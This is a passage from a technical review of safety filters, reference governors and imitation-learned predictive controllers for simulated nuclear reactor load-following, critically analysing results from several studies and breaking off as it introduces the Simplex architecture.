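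The combined controller had about 75% less accumulated tracking error than PID control alone. Park reports no safety violations, but gives figures only for the boiling margin, which never fell below 2.15 against a minimum of 1.3. The results are hard to reconcile with the limit on power changes, 5% of full power a minute. In one test, demand jumped several times by 20% of full power. At the permitted rate, power takes four minutes to catch up, so even one jump would produce a root-mean-square error of about 3.3% over the 3,000-second run. Park's three controllers had errors of 1.0–2.4%, so all of them exceeded the limit unless the simulation smoothed the jumps.

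Other researchers have taken the limits out of the reward. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) puts the axial-offset limit in a predictive controller and trains the policy to copy that controller's actions. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, worked on a 280 MW salt-cooled reactor much like Argonne's. Their learned policy chooses target power levels and schedules pump maintenance, taking pump wear into account. A reference governor checks each target against limits on pump flow and temperature before it goes to the plant.

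## Filters that correct an action before it reaches the plant

A safety filter sits between a controller and the plant. If a model predicts that the controller's proposed action will keep the plant within its limits, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it changes or blocks the action. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that a changed action should stay as close as possible to the proposed one. F-16 fighters carry such a filter, with the pilot as the controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The filter levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

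A filter checks every action during operation and leaves the policy unchanged, whereas a training constraint acts only while the policy is learning. The filter works the same way whether the actions come from a neural network, a PID loop or an operator, so engineers can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again. It is also usually easier to verify than the policy, because it has no economic goals. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself, even with a filter in place.

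A filter also differs from an emergency shutdown, in which the protection system drops the rods once a measurement reaches a fixed setpoint. The filter acts on a prediction, before the plant reaches an operating limit, and the reactor keeps producing power. The filter is part of the control system, and the protection system remains in place as a backup.

A plant can be within its limits but no longer able to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour, which cannot stop in time. In a reactor, the axial offset may be inside its band even though the rods are too weak to counter an approaching xenon swing. A filter therefore has to keep the plant in the safe set, the smaller region from which the available actions can maintain the limits indefinitely.

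### Three designs

A reference governor changes the setpoint and leaves the control loops below it untouched. Let *r<sub>k</sub>* be the requested setpoint at step *k* and *v<sub>k</sub>* the one the governor passes on:

*v<sub>k</sub>* = *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *κ*(*r<sub>k</sub>* − *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>), with 0 ≤ *κ* ≤ 1

The governor computes the largest *κ* for which its model predicts that the limits will be met at every later step if the setpoint stays at *v<sub>k</sub>*. Suppose a reactor is at full power, the requested setpoint is 60%, and the limits allow a setpoint no lower than 65%. The governor can lower the setpoint by 35 of the 40 percentage points requested, so *κ* is 0.875.

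Setting *κ* to zero keeps the previous setpoint, which has already passed the same test. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (Nakano, Garone and Notomista, 2026) points out that a governor can therefore always hold the setpoint constant. But a governor can't correct a policy that moves the rods directly, because such a policy has no setpoint to change. With several setpoints, a single *κ* also limits the change in all of them when only one would break a limit. A variant called the command governor chooses each setpoint separately, and *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022), from Argonne, applies it to a simulated molten-salt loop.

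The second design uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The simplest candidate is the margin to the limit. With *u*<sub>p</sub> for the proposed action, the filter chooses the action *u* that

minimises ‖*u* − *u*<sub>p</sub>‖²

subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

so the margin may shrink no faster than a rate tied to its size. With 1 point of margin and an *α* of 0.1 per minute, it may shrink by at most 0.1 point per minute at first. At half a point, the maximum is 0.05 point per minute. A margin that always shrinks as fast as the rule allows is 0.37 points after 10 minutes and 0.05 after 30, and never reaches zero. A larger *α* lets the controller come closer to the limit before the filter intervenes.

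This calculation is fast because it concerns only the present rate of change. However, the rule is useless if no available action satisfies it, which can happen when actuators are slow or two limits conflict. Engineers have to find a function *h* for which an adequate action always exists, which *Designing Control Barrier Functions Using a Dynamic Backup Policy* (2025) calls "generally challenging". *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) searches for *h* among polynomials, but the computing time grows with the polynomial's degree. Its filter is also designed to stay inactive in the normal operating region, since companies often reject filters that might alter a carefully tuned controller. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns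 a set already known to be safe into a barrier, with one parameter for how early the filter intervenes.

A predictive filter simulates the future. It looks for a sequence of actions *u*<sub>0</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*N*−1</sub> that

minimises ‖*u*<sub>0</sub> − *u*<sub>p</sub>‖²

subject to the plant model, the limits at every step, and *x<sub>N</sub>* ∈ *S*

where *x<sub>N</sub>* is the predicted state at the end of the plan and *S* is the terminal set, a region in which a simple backup controller can keep the plant. This is model predictive control with a different objective. If some plan begins with exactly the proposed action, the filter accepts it. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), the filter also stores its last successful plan and continues with it whenever it cannot find a new one.

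For a nonlinear plant, this search is as hard as ordinary planning. Beja-Battais and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to plan 24 hours of rod movement, so a full predictive filter could cancel the speed advantage of a learned policy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, describes a faster version that simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, and rejects the action if the simulated plant breaks a limit. This takes one simulation, or about 5 seconds with the conventional solver that Beja-Battais and colleagues timed. However, the filter may reject an action that a better backup policy could have made safe.

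### An action that passes a 30-minute check

Suppose the axial offset is zero at 12:00 and may not exceed 5%. Over the next two hours, a xenon swing will raise it by 0.06 points a minute. The controller can insert rods and dilute the boron to compensate, but the pumps limit this correction to 0.02 points a minute. To reduce waste water, a learned policy proposes to wait half an hour before correcting.

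| Time | Offset, correcting from 12:00 | Offset, correcting from 12:30 |
|---|---|---|
| 12:30 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 13:00 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 13:30 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 14:00 | 4.8% | 5.4% |

A filter that looks 30 minutes ahead predicts an offset of 1.8% at 12:30 and allows the delay. After that, no correction can keep the offset below 5% until 14:00. The filter does not detect this at 12:30 or 13:00, because some action would still keep the offset below 5% for the next 30 minutes. At 13:30 no action would, and the crew has to abandon the power schedule or break the limit.

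A barrier function equal to the margin does no better. With an *α* of 0.1 per minute, the filter allows the full drift of 0.06 points a minute until the margin falls to 0.6 points. The strongest correction then slows the drift only to 0.04 points a minute, which exceeds the allowed rate once the margin is below 0.4 points. A valid barrier function would have to subtract the part of the coming swing that the rods cannot counter, so engineers would have to predict the swing before they could write the function.

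Both filters lack recursive feasibility, the property that if an admissible action exists now, one will also exist at every later step. In this example, either a two-hour horizon or a terminal set with the 30-minute horizon would solve the problem. Full correction from 12:30 keeps to the limit if the offset is then at most 5 − 90 × 0.04 = 1.4%. If the filter requires every plan to end at or below that value, the policy can wait only until 12:10.

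A terminal set ensures that a filter with a valid plan now will have one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Suppose the filter has a plan of *N* actions that ends in the set. After the plant carries out the first action, the remaining *N* − 1 still lead into the set, and the backup controller can add one more that keeps the plant there. The filter then has a complete plan for the next step, and the same reasoning applies at each step after that. The argument requires an accurate model and an invariant set, meaning that once the plant is in the set, the backup controller keeps it there without breaking any limit.

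According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the terminal set can be small and simple, because planning over the horizon enlarges the region the filter can certify. For a reactor, the obvious choice is steady operation with settled xenon. But xenon takes about two days to settle after a power change, so the filter would need a two-day plan or a larger set that includes moving xenon. The larger set is hard to compute. A core divided into six layers has 12 amounts of iodine and xenon, and testing ten values of each would mean 10<sup>12</sup> combinations, without counting temperatures, rod positions and boron. Faster methods exist for linear models, but xenon burn-off is nonlinear. Engineers would also have to update the set as the fuel ages and extend it for limits that depend on the past 24 hours.

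### Argonne's reference governor

In the late 1970s, engineers designed a supervisory system to coordinate the actuators of the planned Clinch River Breeder Reactor between 40% and 100% power. In *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors*, Dave, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a reference governor to a simulated 320 MW salt-cooled reactor. The governor adjusts the power setpoint of the reactor's PID loops. Argonne later used the same type of reactor for its constrained training.

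The governor's model is learned, but the system has no learned policy. Dave and colleagues fitted a linear model with 13 variables to 22 simulated manoeuvres. Three of the variables are amounts of the fission products that emit delayed neutrons. No instrument measures these amounts, so a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model's predictions with measurements, estimates them from the reactor's power.

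For the test, Dave and colleagues requested a 40% power cut at 5% a minute and ran the governor's setpoints in Argonne's full physics model. They set a minimum temperature of 428.23°C for the secondary salt entering the heat exchanger. Without the governor, that temperature would have fallen by about 2.2°C. The governor stopped the power cut after 347 seconds, while the salt was still above the minimum, because a change in reactor power takes time to reach the secondary circuit. The temperature continued to fall and settled close to the minimum. When they lowered the minimum by 0.25°C at 700 seconds, the governor immediately resumed the power cut and later stopped it again.

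They then added noise to the sensors and had the governor keep the temperature an extra 0.5°C from the limit. The governor kept this margin, but it is almost a quarter of the 2.2°C change. If the temperature varies roughly in proportion to power, the margin reduces the plant's manoeuvring range by about 9% of full power.

The test is good evidence that a governor can handle a delayed response, since the full model differed from the one used for prediction. But it covered only one type of manoeuvre, and the governor never had to enforce the second temperature limit. The linear model stays fixed, and Dave and colleagues expect it to lose accuracy over weeks or months as fuel burns and equipment fouls. They intend the governor for normal operation, where operators can bypass it, not as a replacement for the protection system.

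### A governor misled by its surrogate

In the study by Lim and colleagues, the learned policy sets hourly power targets a month at a time. Every hour, the governor below it uses a surrogate model of the plant to check the next target against three limits: a minimum flow in each of the two salt circuits and a maximum temperature of 890 K for the secondary salt leaving the heat exchanger.

In one load-following test, the surrogate predicted that the requested power would push this temperature over its maximum, so the governor changed the target. The surrogate calculated that the new target was acceptable, but the temperature still exceeded the limit in the full physics simulation because the surrogate had slightly underestimated its brief rise during the power change. The policy did not cause this breach, so training it further would not have prevented it.

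The surrogate was accurate on average, with an error in core power below 1% over the first day of a simulated year. Its errors were largest during power changes. Lim and colleagues built it to study pump wear over months, and they conclude that it is unreliable close to the plant's limits. A governor intervenes only near those limits, so its model needs to be most accurate there.

A second test simulated a power outage in the steam generator, which made the secondary salt return hotter. The original system could not detect the outage because it measured only core power, which the PID loops kept on target. Lim and colleagues therefore added a measurement of secondary flow and retrained the surrogate on data that included such outages. The salt still exceeded its maximum temperature when the outage began, around hour 12.5, because the governor received no advance signal. It lowered the power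 target at hour 13, but more breaches followed. The surrogate again underestimated the temperature, and the governor was still using an admissible region precomputed with the old surrogate.

Lim and colleagues do not say how long the breaches lasted. Their outage test was also easier than an unexpected fault would be, because they had prepared the surrogate for this kind of fault.

### Two Korean designs

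Park's controller for a small pressurised water reactor combines PID control of the rods, a learned policy for the feedwater, and a correction based on a neural surrogate's forecast. A barrier filter checks the combined command. Its barrier function is the smallest of three margins:

*h* = min(boiling margin − 1.3, 344°C − cladding temperature, 0.05 − rate of power change)

where the rate is the fraction of full power per minute. The filter solves its problem in under a millisecond. It changed the command in fewer than 2% of time steps in steady operation and about 15% during fast power changes. Because Park relied on the filter to limit overshoot, the PID loop could react 2.5 times as strongly as the one in the comparison.

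The results are weak evidence that the filter enforces limits. Park tested the controllers with about a 10% mismatch between model and plant. The combined controller's lowest boiling margin was 2.15, far above the minimum, but PID control without a filter kept an even larger margin of 2.58. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether the filter can enforce this limit.

The rate term in *h* can never exceed 0.05, whereas the boiling term was always at least 0.85, so the rate limit should have governed the filter's decisions almost all the time. But in the test with sudden jumps in demand, the combined controller's largest error was 40.4%, against 16.2% for PID. Smoothed jumps cannot explain this, because at the permitted rate an error that large would take minutes to build up and die away, and the root-mean-square error would exceed 6%, not the 1.54% that Park reports. Park describes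 the peak as an aggressive first response that the filter permits because the boiling margin stays large, but this does not explain why the rate limit did not prevent the peak.

In the system described in *Development Strategy for a Hybrid Load-Following Simulation System* (Kwon, Park and Zee, 2026), a conventional program picks the rod position, and a neural network predicts how the core would respond to it. The program checks power, peaking factors and axial offset one step ahead before it confirms the move. Kwon, Park and Zee first planned to use neural networks throughout, but decided against letting a network choose the rod positions. Training only makes a network less likely to break a rule, so the network may still output a position outside the rods' range or the wrong overlap between groups of rods. Several positions may also produce the same power, which makes the right answer ambiguous.

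The network receives a compressed history of the core, for example the last 10 hours, so that it can account for xenon. To produce training data, Kwon and colleagues simulated 100 fuel arrangements for about four days each, in 10-minute steps, and calculated the effect of 30 rod positions at every step. They report neither the network's accuracy nor any control results. The simulations hold boron constant, although their intended reactor, SMART, uses boron.

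Kwon and colleagues intend their tool for studying whether a core can follow a load schedule, not for running a plant. The one-step check has the same weakness as the 30-minute check above, and it looks even less far ahead. They plan to replace it with a search over the whole schedule, which would address that weakness if the network's predictions stay accurate for that long.

### Allowing for errors in the filter's model

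A filter guarantees only that the limits hold in its model, starting from its estimate of the plant's state. In the axial-offset example, suppose the model predicts a drift of 0.06 points a minute and the real drift is 0.07. Even with full correction from 12:00, the offset reaches 6% by 14:00. The terminal set does not help, because the filter computed it with the same wrong drift. An error in the xenon estimate would have the same effect.

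The simplest remedy is a wider margin. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to each limit based on the errors they expect, and *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) tightens the limit on the next state to cover model error and noise. The buffer has to cover the largest error near the limit, which cannot be determined from a yearly average. In the example, the buffer would have to be 1.2 points, so the filter would have to keep the predicted offset below 3.8%. That is impossible starting from 12:00, so the correction would have to begin earlier. A buffer therefore reduces flexibility, and it does not guarantee recursive feasibility by itself.

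Tube-based designs stop errors from accumulating. The filter plans a path for the model, and a feedback controller pushes the real plant back towards it. If disturbances have a known maximum size, the plant stays within a fixed distance of the path, in a region called the tube, and the filter tightens the limits by that distance. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) proves recursive feasibility for such a filter when the plant is linear. The feedback needs actuator capacity in reserve. In the example, if the planned path already uses the pumps' full capacity, the feedback has none left to correct a faster drift.

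A disturbance larger than the assumed maximum, like the steam-generator outage, can still push the plant out of the region where the filter can enforce the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mode for this case. The filter temporarily treats the limits as soft constraints and chooses actions that bring the plant back into that region.

Engineers can also correct the model during operation. Lim and colleagues used a version of the Kalman filter to adjust some of the surrogate's coefficients and its estimate of the plant's state. In a run with four power changes, measurements every four minutes gave smaller errors in the last two changes than hourly measurements did. But during the second change, the corrections made the surrogate's predictions oscillate more.

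A changing model can also prevent the governor from falling back on its present setpoint. Suppose the governor has lowered power to 65% on the way to a requested 60%, and an updated model then predicts that 65% will break a limit but 68% will not. The formula for *v<sub>k</sub>* allows only values between 65% and 60%, so no available setpoint is admissible, including the present one. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) solves this by letting the governor choose setpoints outside that range. In this example, it could raise power to 68% even though the request is for 60%.

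## Imitating a predictive controller on a pressurised water reactor

One way to get a policy for a safety filter to check is to copy a predictive controller that already keeps to the limits. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), of Université Paris-Saclay and Framatome, did this for boron control in a simulated pressurised water reactor. They wrote their paper, *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their extended version, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, adds harder tests, a safety filter and 20 separate training runs for each network.

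### The task and the expert

In the simulated reactor, an automatic loop moves the control rods to hold the coolant temperature. The controller chooses how much pure or borated water to inject into the primary circuit, within the limits of the pumps. In a reactor designed for constant output, an operator does this by hand. The turbine power follows a schedule that the controller receives 30 minutes ahead but does not set.

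The model divides the core into six layers and follows 22 variables. Fourteen change slowly: the iodine and xenon in each layer, and the boron concentration in the primary circuit and in the auxiliary circuit that feeds it. The other eight, which usually settle in less than a second, are the power in each layer, the rod position and the heat content of the water entering the core.

The expert is a nonlinear MPC. It plans 30 minutes ahead by choosing three injection rates, each held for 10 minutes. It minimises the squared distance between the axial offset and a reference value that depends on turbine power. A hard constraint keeps the axial offset within 5 percentage points of this reference at every one-minute step. Beja-Battais and colleagues call this a safety constraint, but it is an operating limit in the sense used here. The objective has no term for waste water, rod wear or revenue,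 so a low value means only that the axial offset stays close to its reference.

The expert predicts thirty minutes ahead, which covers the delay before boron takes effect but not the xenon peak several hours after a power reduction. It can therefore plan for only the next half hour of a xenon swing, and a perfect copy would have the same weakness.

The expert is also fairly fast already. One plan can take up to a minute, but a whole 48-hour run takes about 312 seconds, including 20 seconds to simulate the reactor. The size of the training set suggests that the expert plans every 10 minutes, so each plan takes about one second on average. At that speed, a workstation could easily keep up with a real reactor. The team argues for imitation on the grounds that embedded control hardware is much slower, and that planning with other cost functions or limits can require too much computation. In Beja-Battais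 and colleagues' earlier study, for example, each 24-hour plan took about 20 minutes.

### Collecting examples and training the network

The team produced training data by running the expert on about 260 random 48-hour schedules, with low demand at night and high demand in the mornings and evenings. This took about 24 hours of computing and gave roughly 80,000 examples. Each example pairs the reactor's state and the next 30 minutes of scheduled power with the expert's three injection rates.

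In the earlier study, examples were much harder to produce, and the network trained to imitate them fitted them well but did poorly on new schedules. That network had to predict 144 rod speeds, whereas the new one predicts only three numbers.

The expert's own runs do not show how to recover from copying errors. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of a run, even in a stable system, and gives preliminary evidence that examples covering a wide range of states prevent this. Beja-Battais and colleagues widened their coverage with a method called dataset aggregation:

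1. The trained policy controls the simulated reactor.
2. The expert calculates what it would have done in each state the policy reaches.
3. The team adds these examples to the training set and trains the policy again.

One round of this raised the total to about 115,000 examples. Every network in the study had the same extra round, so the results do not show how much it helped.

The network has three encoders, which are small networks that convert their inputs into a set of numbers. One receives the slow variables, one the fast variables and one the power schedule. A fourth network combines their outputs and calculates the injection rates. The team wanted to summarise each group of variables before mixing them because brief changes in power barely affect xenon within 30 minutes, while power depends strongly on xenon and boron.

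For comparison, they trained networks with a single shared encoder, at the same size and at double the size. They also trained a version with separate encoders in which training discouraged each encoder's outputs from duplicating one another ("decorrelated" in the tables below). They chose the separate encoders' output sizes from 91 combinations. The shared encoder had no such setting to tune, which may have given the separate design a small advantage.

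### Acting alone and with a check

In the simplest arrangement, the policy acts alone. The extended paper also tests a check adapted from *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023). In the original method, a network proposes a whole plan and the controller simulates it with a model. The controller uses the plan only if it keeps to the limits, ends in a terminal set and does at least as well on the control objective as a backup plan. The backup is the unused part of the last accepted plan, followed by one action from a simple terminal controller. In Hose and colleagues' quadcopter simulations, the network kept to the limits in 84.8% of runs alone and in all runs with the check.

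Beja-Battais and colleagues could not compute a terminal set for the reactor, so their controller instead simulates the proposed 30-minute plan and accepts it if the axial offset stays within its limit at every step. Otherwise, it calls the expert to make a new plan.

The team tested each network on 500 new 48-hour schedules of the kind used in training, and on 175 schedules with sudden reversals. The table gives the feasibility rate, averaged over 20 training runs, with the cost as a multiple of the expert's in brackets. The expert would score 100% in every column because the team used only schedules on which the expert keeps to the limit.

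| Network | Usual schedules, alone | Usual schedules, with check | Reversals, alone | Reversals, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 94.2% (1.17) | 99.8% (1.09) | 10.2% (4.71) | 98.7% (1.26) |
| Shared encoder, double size | 93.6% (1.13) | 99.8% (1.07) | 11.8% (4.30) | 98.7% (1.22) |
| Separate encoders | 97.4% (1.07) | 99.9% (1.05) | 24.8% (2.89) | 98.6% (1.14) |
| Separate encoders, decorrelated | 97.0% (1.08) | 99.9% (1.06) | 25.6% (3.18) | 98.5% (1.18) |

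On the usual schedules, a policy acting alone would break the limit about once every one to two and a half months of continuous load following, compared with roughly once every three to five years with the check.

A run took about 20 seconds with a policy acting alone, 15 times faster than with the expert. With the check it took about 46 seconds, or 6.8 times faster. These times include 20 seconds to simulate the reactor, which a real plant would not need to do. Excluding the simulation, the checked controller is about 11 times faster than the expert. The controller rejected 1.6% of the plans, which is four or five in a 48-hour run if it plans every 10 minutes.

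The slowest decision matters more than the average speed, and it is no faster than before because the expert still has to make a full plan after a rejection. Rejections also tend to come when the reactor is hardest to control. On an embedded computer ten times slower than the workstation, a plan that now takes a minute would take 10 minutes, the whole interval between decisions. Hose and colleagues' original design avoids this delay because it always has a backup plan ready.

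### When the schedule reverses

The schedules with reversals represent a grid operator cancelling a planned change and requesting the opposite one at short notice. No such reversals occurred in training. Policies acting alone kept to the limit in only 10% to 26% of these runs, at three to five times the expert's cost. The workshop paper shows the same kind of failure in an ordinary test run. About 15 hours in, power was rising when the schedule suddenly called for a decrease. The policy let the axial offset fall below −5%, while the expert kept it inside the band.

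With the check, the feasibility rate returned to about 98.6%, even though the share of rejected plans only doubled, to 3.1%, or about nine plans in 48 hours. A few interventions by the expert were therefore enough to prevent most of the failures that would have occurred with the policy alone. Within each test, the rejection rate was nearly the same for all four networks. Beja-Battais and colleagues infer that rejections come from a few situations that are hard for any policy, rather than from the average copying error.

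The check did not prevent every breach, even though the expert kept to the limit on all of these schedules when it was in control from the start. The breaches probably occurred because the policy sometimes took the reactor to a state from which the expert could no longer find an admissible plan. Each of the policy's plans could pass the 30-minute check on the way there, as in the earlier example of a delayed boron correction. The expert's solver may also have missed a plan that existed, since it stops after 30 rounds of improvement. The team acknowledges that without a terminal set, the check does not guarantee recursive feasibility.

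### Accuracy and feasibility

In the workshop paper, Beja-Battais and colleagues argue that a policy can copy the expert more accurately without keeping to the limit more often. They write that the average error can improve while feasibility "moves in the opposite direction". They ran each network 1,000 times but apparently trained each one only once. The extended paper repeats the comparison with 20 trainings, so it can test the claim. The error in the table is the relative difference between the policy's injection rates and the expert's.

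| Network | Error, one training | Feasibility rate, one training | Error, 20 trainings | Feasibility rate, 20 trainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.80% | 94.1% | 0.99% | 94.2% |
| Shared encoder, double size | 0.98% | 92.2% | 0.88% | 93.6% |
| Separate encoders | 0.78% | 97.8% | 0.70% | 97.4% |
| Separate encoders, decorrelated | 0.68% | 95.3% | 0.75% | 97.0% |

In this study, accuracy and feasibility mostly improved together, and the evidence that they can move in opposite directions is weak. When each network was trained once, the most accurate had a feasibility rate 2.5 points below that of the second most accurate. With 20 trainings each, the most accurate network also had the highest feasibility rate. The only remaining exception was the larger shared encoder, which was more accurate than the smaller one but broke the limit slightly more often. That difference was 0.6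 points, while repeated trainings of the same network varied by 1 to 2 points.

The evidence strongly supports a more modest version of the claim, that high accuracy is not enough for feasibility. These policies all had an average error of 1% or less, yet they broke the limit in about 2% to 8% of runs. A run contains about 288 decisions, and a single bad one can cause a breach. If breaches were independent, a feasibility rate of 97.4% would correspond to one failed decision in about 11,000. Errors that rare hardly change the average, so training that minimises the average error does little to remove them.

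Studies outside the nuclear field suggest the same. *SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) builds control policies from short formulas. A formula fitted to the actions of a trained neural network broke an obstacle constraint and had up to ten times the tracking error of one trained directly on the simulated system's performance. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) compares a driving controller that keeps its optimiser with a larger network that copies the same teacher and outputs the controls directly. The larger network kept to the constraints much less well.

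Changing the training can reduce violations. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) describes a method that alternates ordinary imitation with steps that move the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. In simulated car racing, this cut the share of runs with a violation from 15% to 1% without slowing the laps, and the finished policy needed no filter. Adding a penalty for violations to the imitation objective instead left about six times as many. Beja-Battais and colleagues trained their policies only to match the expert's actions, so this method might improve them. However, even 1% of runs is more than their check lets through on the usual schedules.

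### What the filter and the policy each contribute

Beja-Battais and colleagues summarise their results as "the filter provides safety, while the policy provides performance". The first table partly supports this. With the check, every network had almost the same feasibility rate, but the cost still depended on which network made the plans. On the schedules with reversals, the cost was 14% above the expert's with separate encoders and 26% above with the smaller shared encoder.

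But the filter also provides much of the performance. On the same schedules, it cut the shared encoder's cost from 4.71 to 1.26 times the expert's. The cost rises when the policy lets the axial offset drift out of its band, so preventing the breach also prevents most of the extra cost. The claim would be more informative if the cost measured something separate from the limit, such as waste water. A policy could then keep to the limit and still have a high cost, which a check on the axial offset alone would not correct.

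The policy also affects safety, because its earlier actions determine whether the expert can still find an admissible plan. The filter only detects a bad plan, and the expert has to replace it. An operator who relied on this arrangement would therefore have to trust the expert and its model as well as the filter.

In Hose and colleagues' original method, the check also compares how well the network's plan and the backup plan meet the control objective. Their controller for a simulated chemical reactor used the backup plan at nearly half of all steps, almost always because the network's plan did worse on that objective rather than because it broke a limit. Beja-Battais and colleagues dropped this comparison, so their check accepts any plan that keeps to the limit, however poor it is otherwise.

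### Requests that even the expert cannot follow

A grid operator may request a power change for which no injection of water can keep the axial offset within its limit. The team compared the size of the breaches on 500 aggressive schedules where the expert itself broke the limit. Without the check, the policies with separate encoders had breaches about 20% larger than the expert's, and those with shared encoders had breaches 34% to 44% larger. When the schedules also contained sudden reversals, the policies' breaches were 10 to 24 times as large as the expert's. With the check, they were within 1% of the expert's in both tests.

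This result is useful because a controller that handles ordinary requests well could still breach the limits by much more than the expert when a request is impossible to meet. However, the paper gives the breaches only as multiples of the expert's, so the axial offset may have left its band by a fraction of a point or by many points.

Every version of the controller takes the turbine power as an input it cannot change, so none can miss the power target to keep to the limit. If no injection rate keeps the axial offset in its band, the turbine still follows the schedule and the reactor breaks the limit. To prevent this, a reference governor or the crew, perhaps advised by OAPS, would have to slow or postpone the power change.

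### The policy as a first guess

The workshop paper tests a more cautious arrangement. The expert makes every plan, but its optimiser starts from the policy's three injection rates instead of its own previous plan shifted forward in time. The cost was within about 1% of the expert's with its usual starting plan. A run took 286 to 294 seconds instead of 348, a saving of about 16% to 18% that the team rounds to 15%. They report a larger saving after a last-minute schedule change, when the previous plan is of little use, but give no figure.

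Three of the four networks had a feasibility rate of 100%. The one with the larger shared encoder had a rate of 99.6%, as four of its 1,000 runs broke the limit. The expert had no such failures with its usual starting plan. Beja-Battais and colleagues write that the solver certifies feasibility whatever the policy's output, but these four runs show that the first guess the policy gives the solver can still affect whether the limit is met. The planning problem is non-convex, so the solver can reach different plans depending on where it starts. It also stops after 30 rounds, even if it has not found a plan that meets the limit.

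Other studies have had mixed results with learned first guesses. Hose and colleagues cite one study in which such guesses doubled the speed of an optimiser for linear systems, and another in which they increased the average computing time on nonlinear problems. In the earlier study of 24-hour reactor plans, when the schedule had suddenly changed, starting from a cloned first guess instead of no rod movement halved the median cost after 20 rounds. In the worst run, though, the cost was more than nine times as high.

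For the half-hour boron problem, using the policy to give the optimiser a first guess seems better than letting the policy act with a check. The checked policy saves more time, but the full optimiser needs only about a second per plan on average, so the extra saving has little practical value on a workstation. The checked policy becomes attractive when the optimiser cannot finish every plan in time, though such a system would also need a backup faster than the optimiser.

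### From the simulator to a plant

All of these results come from one simulator, and Framatome's confidentiality rules prevent the team from releasing the code or data. The papers describe only one reactor model. The expert uses it to plan, the extended paper's filter uses it to check plans, and it apparently also simulates the plant. If so, the filter's predictions are almost exact in these tests. A real reactor would differ from the model, so the filter would also accept some plans that break the limit, as Lim and colleagues' governor did when its surrogate underestimated a temperature.

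The model has no horizontal detail, and the only operating limit in the tests is on axial offset. A policy could stay within that limit and still exceed one on local heat rate or rod insertion. In the tests, the policy also appears to receive the exact simulated amounts of iodine and xenon in each layer, which a plant would have to estimate.

The reactor's physical parameters stay constant throughout the tests, but in a real core the same injection of pure water has less effect late in the fuel cycle. The team says its tests cover changing conditions within a fixed system, not changes to the system itself. The policy always receives the next 30 minutes of the schedule, but Dupré and Grossetête report that requests to operators sometimes come less than 20 minutes before a power change.

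Testing only on schedules that the expert can follow raises the feasibility rates, including the 99.8%. The team does not report how many random schedules it discarded because the expert failed on them. The selection is fair for judging how well the policy copies the expert, but the rates do not show how often the reactor would stay within its limit under all the requests a grid operator might make.

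Engineers have little experience with this type of controller on real equipment in any industry. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* finds only a few hardware applications of networks that imitate predictive controllers, in power electronics, robotics and car control units.

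## Fallback to conventional control and the protection system

A fallback takes over from the learned controller, whereas a safety filter corrects the controller's action and leaves it in charge. The plant may need a fallback because a monitor has rejected the controller's actions, the controller's computer has stopped, or the crew no longer trusts the controller. The fallback can be an optimiser, a set of PID loops, the operators or a shutdown.

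An online optimiser used as a fallback can keep following the grid's schedule. In Beja-Battais and colleagues' system, the expert does this when a check rejects a cloned plan. But the optimiser needs an accurate model and enough time to finish, and it may have neither in an unusual situation.

When the plant falls back to conventional control, PID loops take over within about a second and hold a fixed setpoint. If the learned controller only adjusts setpoints, engineers can freeze the setpoints at their last accepted values and leave the loops running. The plant then stops following demand, and its owner pays for the deviation.

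Operators can deal with faults that no designer foresaw, but they need minutes to work out what has happened.

A shutdown is quick and does not depend on the control system, but it is expensive because xenon can delay the restart. In the single-point equations, xenon climbs to 193% of its full-power level about eight and a half hours after a shutdown from full power, and takes about 27 hours to return to its starting level. At its peak, it removes almost 2% more reactivity than before the shutdown. Late in the fuel cycle, when little boron is left to dilute, the crew may be unable to restart the reactor until much of the xenon has decayed. Each day a 1,000 MW reactor is offline costs about €1.5 million in lost sales at the average French electricity price for the first half of 2026.

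### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* credits to Sha (2001), is a common design for switching between controllers. It combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simpler verified controller, and a monitor that selects which of them acts. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running.

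The monitor's switching rule follows from what the verified controller can do. Let *φ*(*t*; *x*) be the state the plant reaches after a time *t* if it starts in state *x* under the verified controller. The recoverable set is

*R* = {*x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) is within the limits for all *t* ≥ 0}

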